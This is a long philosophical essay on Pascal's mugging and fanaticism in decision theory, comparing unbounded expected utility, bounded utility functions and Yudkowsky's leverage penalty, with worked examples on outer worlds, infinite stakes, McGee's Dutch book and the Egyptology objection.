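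Wilkinson models the background uncertainty in this example with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve whose tails shrink very slowly. Its width must be at least the sure good divided by the gamble's probability of paying off. If the sure good is one life and the probability is 10^-100, the width must be at least 10^100 lives. Uncertainty about outer worlds, unlike uncertainty about a Bronze Age civilisation, could plausibly be that large. An agent that takes outer worlds seriously may therefore have to accept some extreme gambles even if it rejects fanaticism as a general principle.

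### Gambles better than all their prizes

Fanaticism creates trouble when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatic faces a problem like the St Petersburg game, even one who doesn't calculate expected values. For any payoff, fanaticism guarantees a second so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. These chances can be combined into a single gamble, with a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on. Each prize is worth less than the chance of the next prize alone, so the whole gamble is better than any prize it can pay.

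This violates what Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other gamble. The new gamble is better than each of its own outcomes, but it cannot be better than itself. A fanatic who has played once will therefore always want to give up the winnings, whatever they are, for another turn. In *Infinite Prospects* (2020), Russell and Isaacs attribute the problem to the agent's preferences rather than to infinite utilities. Agents with these preferences cannot assign the game any value that an outcome could have, and they violate an infinite version of the sure thing principle. The ordinary version is, roughly, that an option which is better whatever happens is better overall.

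These gambles also undermine the Indology objection, which assumes that if one option would be no better than another on every possible answer to some question, then it is no better now. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, proves that anyone who accepts both this assumption and stochastic dominance must reject fanaticism. If every prize in one of two independent gambles of this kind is made slightly larger, that gamble becomes better than the other by stochastic dominance. But once its result is known, it is worth only a finite prize, and the other gamble, still unplayed, is better than that prize. So the fanatic also prefers an option while knowing that learning its result, whatever it is, would reverse the preference. Wilkinson found this irrational in those who reject fanaticism.

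The principle that lives one cannot affect should not alter one's ranking of gambles faces a similar difficulty. Russell considers a St Petersburg lottery, W, that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives, depending on when a coin first lands heads. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7, …), so W is better than either. If distant lives make no difference to the ranking, then W here and another W in a distant galaxy should together be better than X here and Y there.

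An extra coin flip can link X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. This doesn't change the odds for either X or Y, but together they now always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so the pair that was supposed to be better is no better. If only the number of happy lives matters, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore let distant lives affect some choices. Critics had raised this as a problem only for opponents of fanaticism.

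Fanatics can keep these principles for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell finds that, for these gambles, the rule about distant lives is consistent with stochastic dominance and still implies fanaticism when combined with the assumption that losses in one place can always be made up elsewhere. A weaker form of the Indology argument also survives, and it shows that one must accept either fanaticism about gains or its counterpart for losses, on which an agent should accept a sure harm to avoid even a tiny risk of a great enough one. The 2007 stranger threatens to kill people, so that case needs only the version for losses. Russell thinks fanaticism is still consistent but has lost the elegance that once counted in its favor.

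The restriction to finitely many outcomes does little to help an agent like de Blanc's. Even crossing the road is something like a St Petersburg gamble for such an agent, so it cannot dismiss the paradoxes as merely hypothetical.

### From this universe to richer ones

Some people already accept that a tiny chance of affecting vast stakes within the known universe can outweigh ordinary benefits. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could hold 10^23 human beings. On his most conservative estimate, as Russell reports it, lowering the risk by one part in 10^24 of a catastrophe that prevents such a future would be better than saving a hundred thousand lives directly. The chain reaches a probability of 10^-24 after about 5,500 trades.

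In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Wei Dai asks why anyone moved by this argument should consider only our universe. Dai suggests that someone who first learns how much of our universe is unused may feel wonder and then disappointment that it is not larger. It cannot support 3↑↑↑3 human lifetimes or infinite computation, but other universes might. If happy lives are equally valuable wherever they occur, the reason to care about distant galaxies is also a reason to care about universes with far more room, and a stronger one if we can affect them.

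Dai's argument that we might affect universes richer than ours starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, the idea that every mathematical structure exists. If that is true, many simulations of our universe are probably running in universes with much greater computing power. Dai's simulators can have any laws of physics, whereas Bostrom's simulation argument was mainly about descendants of people like us simulating their ancestors in a universe like ours. A superintelligence descended from us could use part of our universe's resources to find the richer universes that run us and work out which of our actions would be best for them. Dai lists several ways our actions might affect those universes, including through flaws in the simulating computer or the kindness of its operators.

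The appeal to consistency is strongest against someone who supports work to prevent human extinction because they think a minute chance of helping 10^23 people is worth a great sacrifice. It is weaker against people who, like Yudkowsky, think the chance of success is respectable, because they can care about the size of the future without accepting any of the trades near the bottom of the chain.

Dai is "not sure" whether the proposal is a form of Pascal's mugging. A solution to the mugging might show that we should not try to leave our simulation, just as we should not pay the mugger, but Dai does not think the analogy is close enough to make this very likely. More importantly, the proposal is to get into a position where we, or our successors, can work out the right thing to do, rather than to give anything up now. Dai fears that a civilisation without enough skill in philosophy would make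 a mistake in a long chain of reasoning that no experiment can check, and would waste more value than our universe could contain. Dai therefore wants advanced AI systems whose competence in philosophy keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' errors.

This is a good answer to the charge of gullibility, and one later reader drew the natural conclusion from *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that people with present-day human brains should not try to influence other universes at all. But it does not fully solve the problem, because preparation also uses resources. Preparation is not Pascalian if it requires few resources or is worthwhile for other reasons. But if its only justification is a minute chance of an enormous payoff in a richer universe, then funding the research is a way of paying Pascal's mugger. Dai writes of using "some fraction" of our universe's resources.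 An agent that simply followed the larger stakes would keep increasing that fraction as long as more research made success any more likely.

The agent would also have trouble deciding which world to work for. The world that computes ours may itself be running inside a larger one, which is less probable but has room for far more people. The reasoning that led the agent to put the outer world's stakes ahead of ours applies again to the larger one. No observation could assure the agent that a particular world is base reality, so it could never be confident that it had found the largest stakes.

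The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), describes a related regress in the evidence. Suppose we conclude that we are simulated because simulated people like us outnumber unsimulated ones. If there are also many simulations within simulations, then by the same reasoning we are probably two layers down, and then three.

### Infinite stakes

Anyone who accepts fanaticism about finite payoffs must also accept that any chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite good for certain. Beckstead and Thomas prove this without using expected values. By fanaticism, for any sure finite good and any tiny probability, there is a finite payoff so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. The same probability of an infinite payoff is at least as good as that gamble, so by transitivity it is also better than the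 sure good.

For someone who is fanatical about finite payoffs, a lower probability has to be offset by a larger payoff, so evidence against the stranger's story can still make his offer too small. If the payoff is infinite, no evidence is enough unless it makes the agent completely certain that the payoff is impossible. Carlsmith imagines a world in which everyone is miserable. A blue button is certain to turn it into a utopia that lasts trillions of years. A red button has one chance in Graham's number, which is far larger even than 3↑↑↑↑3, of creating a utopia that lasts forever. Anyone who gives infinite payoffs this priority would press the red button, even if it were also certain to kill a trillion children.

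Infinite stakes therefore outweigh astronomical finite ones, including the stranger's 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, with which the argument for looking beyond this universe began. Those lives now matter no more than the five dollars did when weighed against them. If keeping the money raises the chance of an infinite good by any amount, the agent should keep it.

Carlsmith notes that, on current science, the speed of light and the growth of entropy keep the effects we can cause finite. But an outer world need not share these laws, so if we live in a simulation, it is easier to believe in an infinite base reality where one act can have infinitely many effects. Outer worlds are thus one of the more credible ways for an infinite payoff to enter an agent's calculations, and any credence above zero is enough. If we are simulated, the usual reasons for excluding infinite effects may not hold, but it does not follow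 that our acts have them.

After setting aside everything finite, the agent still has to choose among infinite prospects, and its arithmetic can't guide that choice. As in Pascal's wager, the smallest chance of heaven has the same infinite expected value as the certainty of it. Adding up the lives does not help either. Carlsmith describes a world with infinitely many people at a welfare of +2 and infinitely many at −1. The total grows without limit if one counts them alternately, but falls without limit if one counts three people at −1 for each one at +2. The people are the same either way, and nothing about them determines the order in which to count.

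A dominance principle can settle some comparisons, such as the one between certain heaven and almost certainly no heaven. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a natural principle of this kind, it is always better to raise the chance of the same infinite payoff, whatever finite good the agent gives up. They describe descendants of ours who believe, almost with certainty and correctly, that infinite payoffs are impossible. These descendants can use their resources to build an excellent finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve an infinite one. If they rank infinite payoffs above everything finite, they will probably spend nearly all their resources on the search. They will grow surer every year that it is hopeless, but they will continue because they are never certain.

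For now, the theory's practical implications may be less strange than the theory itself. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a flourishing civilisation would be in the best position to find an infinite payoff if one exists, so both finite and infinite considerations favour helping our descendants to survive and prosper. The reasons would still be peculiar, since the main reason to quit smoking would be to live long enough for somebody to discover how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor benefit.

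Carlsmith, much like Dai, advises aiming for a wiser and more capable civilisation that can understand these questions better than we do. He thinks this aim might change how much risk to take over the size of the future. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would give up one certain galaxy for a 0.00001 per cent chance of a billion, since the expected number of galaxies is a hundred. Someone hoping for an infinite payoff might keep the one galaxy, because it may provide all the resources needed for the discovery.

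We can leave the question to wiser successors only if they will exist. Carlsmith thinks we are much less likely to have a large future if we are simulated, because simulating one would take a great deal of computing power. So if the hypotheses that make outer worlds important are true, the successors who were supposed to decide may never exist.

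## Bounding the utility function

The arguments for following the larger stakes all depend on prizes that can keep getting better. In the devil's chain of trades, for example, a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for the lower probability. For an agent with a bounded utility function, eventually no increase is big enough, so at some point in the chain it refuses to trade. This makes it timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

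### The most a hypothesis can matter

Let R be the distance between the agent's lowest and highest possible utilities, and let p be the probability of some hypothesis, which does not depend on what the agent does. The expected utility of an act is p times its average utility if the hypothesis is true, plus (1 − p) times its average utility if it is false. If the hypothesis is true, the average utilities of two acts differ by at most R, so this case contributes at most pR to the difference between their expected utilities.

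Suppose one unit of utility is the value of saving a life in ordinary circumstances, and R is 10^10 lives. If the stranger's story has a probability of 10^-100, it can shift expected utility by at most 10^-90 of a life, however many people he claims to hold. At Wilkinson's price of $2,000 to prevent one death, five dollars is worth 0.0025 of a life. The agent should keep its money unless its credence in the story is at least 2.5 × 10^-13, or one in four trillion. The same limit applies to infinite rewards, since even an eternal utopia can add at most R.

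The limit also applies to hypotheses taken together. If all the hypotheses a computer has not yet examined have a combined probability of 10^-20, they can shift the result by at most 10^-10 of a life, so the computer can safely stop. This is why a bound provides the convergence that de Blanc showed was missing.

### McGee's Dutch book

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that an agent with an unbounded utility function will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The argument does not require utility to be linear in anything or any single outcome to be infinitely good, as Yudkowsky notes in his restatement, *Trust in Bayes*.

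In one version, someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads and offers the agent these bets, measured in units of utility:

| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if heads comes on toss 1 | 3 if heads comes on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if heads comes on toss 2 | 9 if heads comes on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if heads comes on toss 3 | 21 if heads comes on toss 4 | 1/16 |

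The series continues forever. Each loss is one more than the previous bet's prize, and each prize is one more than twice the loss. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so the agent accepts them all. But if the coin first lands heads on toss 3, the agent wins 9 on bet 2, loses 10 on bet 3, and gets nothing from the other bets, for a net loss of 1. The net loss is the same whichever toss first lands heads. The expected gains add up to ½, yet the agent is certain to lose 1 unless the coin never lands heads, which has probability zero.

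An agent with a range of 10^10 is safe from this, because the prize for bet 32 would be nearly 13 billion units, so nobody can offer it more than 31 of the bets. If it takes all 31, it will probably lose 1 unit, but it has one chance in 4.3 billion of winning 6.4 billion units, so the package is worth taking.

Neel Krishnaswami, who brought McGee's proof into the 2007 discussion of Pascal's mugging, pointed out that a complexity prior commits an agent to infinitely many possible states of the world, as the proof requires. Krishnaswami later explained that with bounded utilities, the expected value of the whole series of bets equals the sum of their individual expected values. An agent that judges each bet separately will then not go wrong overall.

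One objection is that nobody will ever make infinitely many bets. McGee accepted this but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a 2025 essay in favour of bounded utility, quotes the passage. Yudkowsky answered that any finite number of the bets is worth taking, but that this doesn't mean taking all of them is. One commenter on the essay compared the puzzle to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to come to plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms, but doesn't lead anyone to conclude that there is a largest whole number.

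Another commenter suggested that utility could be unbounded as long as its expected value is finite. If each planet is worth 1 and the probability of exactly n planets is 2^-n, the expected utility is 2. That is correct, but it requires large numbers of planets to be improbable enough, and a complexity prior does not make them so.

McGee's argument seems too weak to settle the matter alone, since the loss appears only at infinity. The failure of convergence is a better reason for a bound because it affects even an agent facing a single choice. The theorems that justify using utilities also support a bound. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from conditions on an agent's preferences, and the utilities it yields are always bounded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem permits unbounded utilities, but it guarantees that they describe the agent's preferences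 only for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

### Mennen's case against linear utility

Bounding utility would be a poor remedy if each extra happy life added the same amount of value. Alex Mennen, in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, argues that few people value lives this way. Suppose humanity can either become a civilisation of 10^100 happy people for certain, or take a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but Mennen expects almost everyone to refuse it. Since neither the probabilities nor the ratio between the populations is extreme, the usual reasons for refusing Pascal's mugger do not apply.

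Mennen also imagines an offer to repeat the next year for the rest of one's life, losing all memory of it each time. Even someone who expected next year to be better than average would probably decline. If the value of a life were just the sum of the value of its years, declining would be a mistake.

One reader replied that people misjudge the two civilisations because they compare the exponents, 100 and 102, which look similar. This reader would tentatively take the gamble. Mennen agreed that people are often irrationally insensitive to scale, but could not accept a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything for a chance to make an already vast population a hundred times larger.

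Even if Mennen is right, the example shows only that utility grows more slowly than population. An agent whose utility was the number of digits in the population would also choose the guaranteed 10^100 lives. Its utility would still be unbounded, and a mugger could persuade it by offering 10^(10^110) lives, even if it gave the offer a credence of only 10^-100.

Mennen bases the argument for the bound itself on the mugging. An expected utility maximiser with an unbounded utility function would pay the mugger at any probability above zero if the promised prize were good enough. Mennen concludes that people who would refuse however large the prize must have bounded utility functions, but this follows only if they maximise expected utility. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* noted that someone could value saving a billion lives for certain a thousand times as much as saving a million,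 yet give almost no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the billion. Such a person would also refuse the mugger.

The essay's own case for a bound is mostly introspective. When its author imagines better and better utopias, their value seems to approach a limit, whether the improvement comes from adding happy people or from making one person happier. The limit has to cover both, because otherwise a mugger could offer to make a single person unboundedly well off. A commenter wondered whether the impression of a limit merely reflects how quickly people get used to good things.

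### When outer worlds fill the range

A bound protects against tiny probabilities, but outer worlds can still matter a great deal. Suppose an agent's utility function has a range equivalent to 10^10 lives, and the agent has a 1 per cent credence that its act will decide outer stakes worth 80 per cent of that range. The expected effect is 0.01 × 0.8 × 10^10, or 80 million lives. If the 1 per cent is only the agent's credence that the outer world exists, and its act would then have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding those stakes, the expected effect is still 80 lives. The bound does at least end the search for ever larger worlds, since they could add at most the remaining 20 per cent.

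A stranger problem arises if the bounded total includes everyone in the outer worlds. Let N be the number of happy lives in all worlds together, and let utility be u = 1 − e^(−N/K). The constant K determines how quickly the range fills up. The first K lives bring utility to 0.63 and the first 3K bring it to 0.95, but no number of lives brings it to 1. If N₀ lives already exist elsewhere, adding g more raises utility by

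e^(−N₀/K) × (1 − e^(−g/K)).

The bracketed term is what the g lives would be worth if nobody else existed. If 50K happy lives already exist outside, any gain here is worth e^(−50), or about 2 × 10^-22, times what it would be worth if nobody else existed.

An agent certain of those 50K lives would choose as before, because the same factor would apply to all its options. But no agent could be certain of them, and the factor is close to 1 under hypotheses where little else exists. An uncertain agent therefore chooses as if it had multiplied its credence in each hypothesis by e^(−N₀/K).

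For example, suppose the agent is almost sure that the galaxies are real and contain 50K happy lives, but thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they are lights on a painted backdrop with nobody behind it. One plan will save a million lives if the galaxies are real and none otherwise. Another will save one life, but only if the galaxies are a backdrop. If saving a life in an otherwise empty world is worth 1, the first plan is worth about 2 × 10^-16 and the second 10^-9. The agent should therefore choose the second plan, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

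The pR limit still holds here, since the backdrop hypothesis adds only a billionth of a life. But the limit applies to the amount a hypothesis adds, not to its share of the total, and the probable hypotheses now add almost nothing. An improbable hypothesis can thus dominate a bounded agent's choices because the world it describes contains so little, much as a vast outer world dominates an unbounded agent's.

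Threats against the people outside also become more effective. If the agent were certain of the 50K lives, and K were 10^10, five dollars spent here would be worth only about 5 × 10^-35 of the range. A threat to destroy everything outside could put nearly the whole range at stake, so the agent would pay if its credence in the threat were above 5 × 10^-35. If the agent gives a one-in-a-million chance to there being little else, its five dollars are worth more, and it pays only if its credence is above about 2.5 × 10^-19. This threshold is still far above 10^-100, but far below the earlier one in four trillion.

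In 2007, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* asked whether our universe would "just not count" if the world containing it were much bigger. The commenter thought a bounded utility function would probably imply the opposite, "that only this universe counts". That could be true if the bound applied only to utility in our universe, but if it applies to total utility, our universe counts mainly on the hypotheses in which no large world contains it.

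The exponential formula makes the effect unusually severe. With u = N/(N + K), 50K lives outside would reduce the value of a small gain here by a factor of only about 2,600. But every bounded function has the problem, because the value of any fixed gain here must fall towards zero as the population outside grows.

### The Egyptology objection

Philosophers first used the Egyptology objection against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson brings a similar charge against bounded utility. His principle of Background Independence requires that adding the same amount of value to every possible outcome of two gambles should not change their ranking. Bounded agents generally break it, as this choice under u = N/(N + K) shows:

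| Happy lives elsewhere | Utility of K more for certain | Expected utility of an even chance of 5K more or none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 10K | 0.917 | 0.923 |

The agent should play safe if nobody else has ever lived and gamble if 10,000 people have. To find out which is true, it might need to consult a historian or an astronomer, even though it can't affect those people.

The exponential function 1 − e^(−N/K) satisfies Background Independence, since a known background scales the value each option adds by the same factor. But if N stands for happiness minus suffering, the function has no lower bound, and a mugger who threatens enough suffering can still win. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy Background Independence, so a function bounded at both ends must violate it.

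Even the exponential function fails if the remote facts are linked to the results of the choice. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, says an argument of this kind is perhaps the most compelling one for fanaticism. Suppose one option has a 99 per cent chance of creating 3↑↑↑3 happy lives, and the other creates 10K happy lives only in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. The first is clearly better. Now suppose that 10K happy people lived in the distant past in exactly those cases where the first option would succeed. The first option then leaves a 1 per cent chance that no happy lives ever exist, while the second guarantees at least 10K. Their expected utilities are about 0.99 and 0.99995, so the agent switches to the second.

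Links like this are natural with outer worlds, because which world contains ours may determine both how many other people exist and what our acts achieve. A similar link between ancient Egypt and a choice made today would be odd.

Fanatics cannot rely heavily on the objection, because Russell used linked lotteries to show that their own view has the same fault. Wilkinson acknowledges that no theory can satisfy both stochastic dominance and a fully general ban on remote influences, at least if betterness is transitive, but he maintains that a more careful version of the argument still supports fanaticism.

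Another reply is that remote facts rarely matter much in practice. According to *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, the universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly a straight line over a small enough change, so an agent that bounds the value of the whole universe would behave almost as if its utility were linear, and learning more about Egypt would not change its choices.

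Accepting this reply removes much of the reason for bounding the utility function. A linear agent prefers a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future spread over billions of galaxies, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia in our solar system. If the bounded agent is nearly linear, it prefers the gamble too. The reply also depends on which bounded function is used. Under the exponential function, a gain of 5K is never a small change, however many people live elsewhere.

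A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, citing 2022 work by Kosonen, mentions another problem, unrelated to remote people. A bounded agent may reject an option that is better for everyone in expectation. Suppose K people can either each have one unit of welfare for certain or share one gamble, with an even chance that they all get 2.2 units or all get nothing. The gamble gives each person 1.1 units on average, but the exponential function, applied to total welfare, gives the gamble a value of 0.44 and the safe option 0.63.

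### Bounding only the difference one makes

An agent can keep remote people out of its choices by bounding only the difference it makes. It compares each outcome with what would have happened otherwise and applies the bounded function to the gain or loss. The Egyptians and the 50K people outside are the same on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel out. The mugger's offer still counts for no more than R.

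But the agent may then choose something that is worse by any ordinary standard. Suppose that, if left alone, the world will contain K, 2K or 3K happy lives, each with a probability of one third. An act would turn K into 1.9K, 2K into 2.9K, and 3K into 0.9K. It therefore has a two-thirds chance of gaining 0.9K lives and a one-third chance of losing 2.1K. If gains and losses both follow the exponential curve, each gain counts for 0.59 and the loss for 0.88, so the agent goes ahead. It has exchanged equal chances of K, 2K and 3K lives for equal chances of 0.9K, 1.9K and 2.9K, which violates stochastic dominance.

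If the agent measures each difference from the situation at the time, two more acts of the same kind will look just as good. After all three, each case is back where it began, minus 0.3K. McGee needed infinitely many bets to guarantee a loss, but three acts are enough against this agent. It could avoid this loss by measuring every difference from one fixed starting point, but its choices would then depend on how much good it had already done since that point, which is a local version of the Egyptology objection.

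The agent must also decide how to combine good and bad effects. Forethought finds it more natural to bound the two separately and then add them, but this makes the total very sensitive to small amounts of bad. For example, under the exponential function, a civilisation with 50K good lives and 0.5K equally bad ones has a value of about 0.61. Doubling both numbers lowers the total to 0.37, even though there are still a hundred good lives for each bad one, because the value of the good lives is already near its bound and barely increases. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the bound avoids this, but Forethought considers difference-making views of that kind quite implausible.

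### Where to put the bound

Critics also say that any particular bound is arbitrary. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argued that a bound low enough to affect practical decisions looks like a failure to care about large numbers, while one as high as the numbers that require up-arrow notation would not affect those decisions. The essay's author replied that the right bound is above what humanity can hope for if superintelligent AI goes well, but not wildly above it.

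The exact figure matters less against the mugger than this suggests:

| Range R, in lives | Lowest credence at which to pay five dollars | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^-13 | 42 |
| 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^-26 | 85 |
| 10^80 | 2.5 × 10^-83 | 274 |

A story that takes 332 bits to specify fails in every row, and would fail for any range below about 10^97 lives, so someone who cannot specify their bound can still refuse to pay. The bound matters much more for large stakes within the known universe. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one in a million is worth at most 10,000 lives if the range is 10^10, but could be worth up to 10^17 if the range is 10^23. The choice of charity would then depend on the bound, and the case against the mugger gives no basis for choosing one.

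A theory of value might supply the bound. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, treats variety as valuable in its own right. The more similar a new life is to lives that already exist, the less value it adds. The total value anyone can achieve is limited because, as Forethought puts it, there is "only so much experiential terrain to illuminate". How much this helps against the mugger depends on the size of that terrain. Minds that could differ in just 400 yes-or-no respects would have about 10^120 possible experiences, so the bound stays below 10^97 only if similar experiences overlap a good deal.

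In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts that the value of a life here can still depend on lives elsewhere, but calls this failing "more limited and tamer" than in rival theories. On his view, ancient Egyptians or distant aliens affect the value of a new life only if their experiences are similar enough to those in that life. One critic replied that we probably cannot know whether distant aliens have such experiences, and that with enough aliens the old problem returns. Outer worlds strengthen this reply, because a world with room for 3↑↑↑3 people could easily contain close matches for everyone here, in which case saving any of us would add almost no value.

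## Penalising hypotheses that give one agent vast influence

A leverage penalty gives a hypothesis a lower prior the more people one agent could affect if it were true. Unlike a bounded utility function, the penalty changes the agent's beliefs, so every life still counts in full.

The idea goes back to a comment by the economist Robin Hanson on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Other readers had suggested that worlds in which vast numbers of people get hurt are improbable in themselves. Hanson instead proposed assuming that such worlds have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect" (quoted in Tomasik 2016, *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*). Yudkowsky first read this as another arbitrary penalty, but saw the reason for it when Michael Vassar repeated the point. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's lives,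 so almost all of them have no such control.

Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* in 2013. In a comment on the essay, Hanson said he had hardly thought about the idea in 2007. He broadly agreed with the essay and expected people to propose scenarios that would undermine the solution.

### Why the number cancels

Suppose a world contains N people, and at most ten people decide any one person's fate. Then there are at most 10N pairs of a person and someone who decides that person's fate. Anyone who decides the fate of all N people is the decider in N of these pairs, so at most ten people can have that much influence, and a person picked at random has at most a 10/N chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky also allows each person's fate to depend on up to ten separate occasions, which raises the limit to 100/N. The exact constant matters little, so the limit can be written as c/N.

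Before looking at any evidence, the agent should think of itself as one of the N people, chosen at random. The number of people it can expect to decide for is then N × c/N = c, whether N is a googolplex or 3↑↑↑↑3.

Evidence can raise the figure. Suppose the stranger's story takes k bits to specify, and what the agent sees is L times as probable if it really is the decider as it would be otherwise. As long as the story remains improbable, the expected number of lives at stake is about

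2^-k × c × L.

N cancels out, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number, and he may even lose a little if that number takes more bits to describe. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also proposes a penalty proportional to the stakes, arguing that it bounds the agent's losses. Such an agent values any unsupported promise at no more than a fixed amount, so that is the most a mugger can charge for one.

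The ordinary complexity penalty, 2^-k, has to stay. Yudkowsky imagines a buyer who drops it and gives the stranger's promise a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. Five dollars then saves one life on average, which is already a bargain. The buyer asks whether the stranger would save only 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny. This smaller promise is 500 times as probable, so the penny also saves one life on average.

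The total would not converge either, because a 1/N chance of saving N lives adds one expected life, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives adds another, and so on forever. Under a complexity prior, the weights of all the hypotheses add up to at most 1. With both penalties in place, the expected number of lives whose fate an agent decides, before it has any evidence, is therefore at most c.

### The ordinary case

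Yudkowsky tests whether a penalty this severe would rule out anyone ever mattering much by applying it to the known universe, which could contain 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, each for at most about a century. If the future of the galaxies depends on them, then a group with roughly one part in 10^69 of all the life there will ever be decides what happens to the rest. Yudkowsky, rounding loosely, puts the prior probability of being in that group at about 10^-68.

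That is about 226 bits, which he thinks a person can overcome by looking around the room, since the eyes send the brain about a megabit per second. If only early inhabitants of Earth have experiences like these, then having them identifies a person as an early inhabitant. The evidence only has to be about 10^68 times as probable for an Earthling as for somebody else.

Further claims to importance add little improbability by comparison. Suppose 10,000 people in all of history make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies. For someone who lives on Earth, being one of them adds only about 23 bits. An argument for doubting that a donor could be so important would usually be a better argument for doubting that the donor lives on Earth.

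When Yudkowsky said in another discussion that believing one can affect 10^50 future lives takes "just" 166 bits of evidence, a reader objected that 166 completely independent bits is a lot for a novel argument to provide. The objection has some force, since people make mistakes far more often than once in 10^50 arguments. Yudkowsky answers that one must be equally skeptical of the prior and the evidence. Someone who accepts a prior of 10^-50 at face value, then discounts all the evidence because experts are overconfident, makes the prior impossible to overcome. A person could use the same method to prove that they are not an Earthling.

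However, a detailed dream or simulation would also contain a megabit of sensation, so having that much sensation does not amount to having a megabit of evidence. Yudkowsky's argument works only if deceived observers are rare among the 10^80. He thinks they are, if we take the universe at face value, because too few of its inhabitants would hallucinate a life on Earth by chance.

### The torn sky

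The main objection is Yudkowsky's own, and it gives his essay its title. His Muggle (the Harry Potter books' word for a person without magic) hears a man in the street offer to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and declines, reasoning that the probability of being able to do so much good is about one in a googolplex.

The man's clothes turn into black robes with galaxies in their depths, the sky splits open, and people in the next street scream. Through the gap, the Muggle sees the man at a keyboard, ready to press the button, but still declines. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, more than any human being could receive. Yudkowsky's absurdly generous limit for a lifetime of perception is a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26) to 1. Long before the evidence was strong enough, it would be more probable that the Muggle's neurons had rearranged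 themselves by chance to produce the whole scene.

The Muggle can admit that the mugger is a Matrix Lord, but no evidence can make him believe that the mugger will save a googolplex people in return for the money. The mugger offers to move the planets around and explain the physics of his home universe, then gives up and vanishes.

A few days later, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute finds simple equations that account for dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The Muggle calculates that, if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run about a googolplex people. Everyone on Earth would then have a share in deciding whether those people ever live, and even one ten-trillionth of a googolplex is practically a googolplex. So he tells her that the equations must be wrong.

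This half of the story is more damaging because we know how to treat a simple theory that fits all the data, while most of us have no settled view about how to treat a man who tears the sky open.

The derivation penalises the agent's position in the world rather than the world's laws, which gives the Muggle a strange way out. He could accept the equations but doubt that he is one of the few people on whom a googolplex others depend. Perhaps those others will never exist, whatever anyone does, or perhaps they already exist and he is one of them, mistaken about where he is. A commenter in 2007 noted that reasoning this way commits one to the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because we would otherwise be improbably early members of it. The Muggle could then keep his physics, but he would have to be almost infinitely sure of something about the future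 without astronomical evidence for it.

### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky later noticed that an agent with a leverage penalty need not act like the Muggle, even if it is just as sceptical. Suppose it gives the stranger's promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3, and the torn sky is a billion times as probable if he is honest. The probability that he is honest rises to about 10^9/3↑↑↑3, which is still negligible. But multiplying it by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected value of a billion lives, so the agent pays the five dollars while believing that the stranger is almost certainly lying. It would give the same weight to an offer of 3↑↑↑4 lives backed by equally strong evidence.

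This calculation leaves out the complexity penalty, which Yudkowsky says is also necessary. If the story takes 332 bits to describe and c is 100, evidence of a billion to one makes the offer worth about 10^-89 of a life, and the agent should keep its money. At $2,000 a life, five dollars is worth paying only when the evidence reaches about 2 × 10^95 to 1, or 317 bits. That threshold seems sensible because it is close to the 332 bits that anyone using a complexity prior would need to think the story as likely as not, and it doesn't depend on how many lives the stranger promises.

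Yudkowsky still found this reasoning "overly clever". It bothered him that the agent pays while claiming to be almost certain that the money will do no good. He thought that if the sky opened, he would instead conclude that he had been wrong to give the story such a low prior, and would start listening to the mugger.

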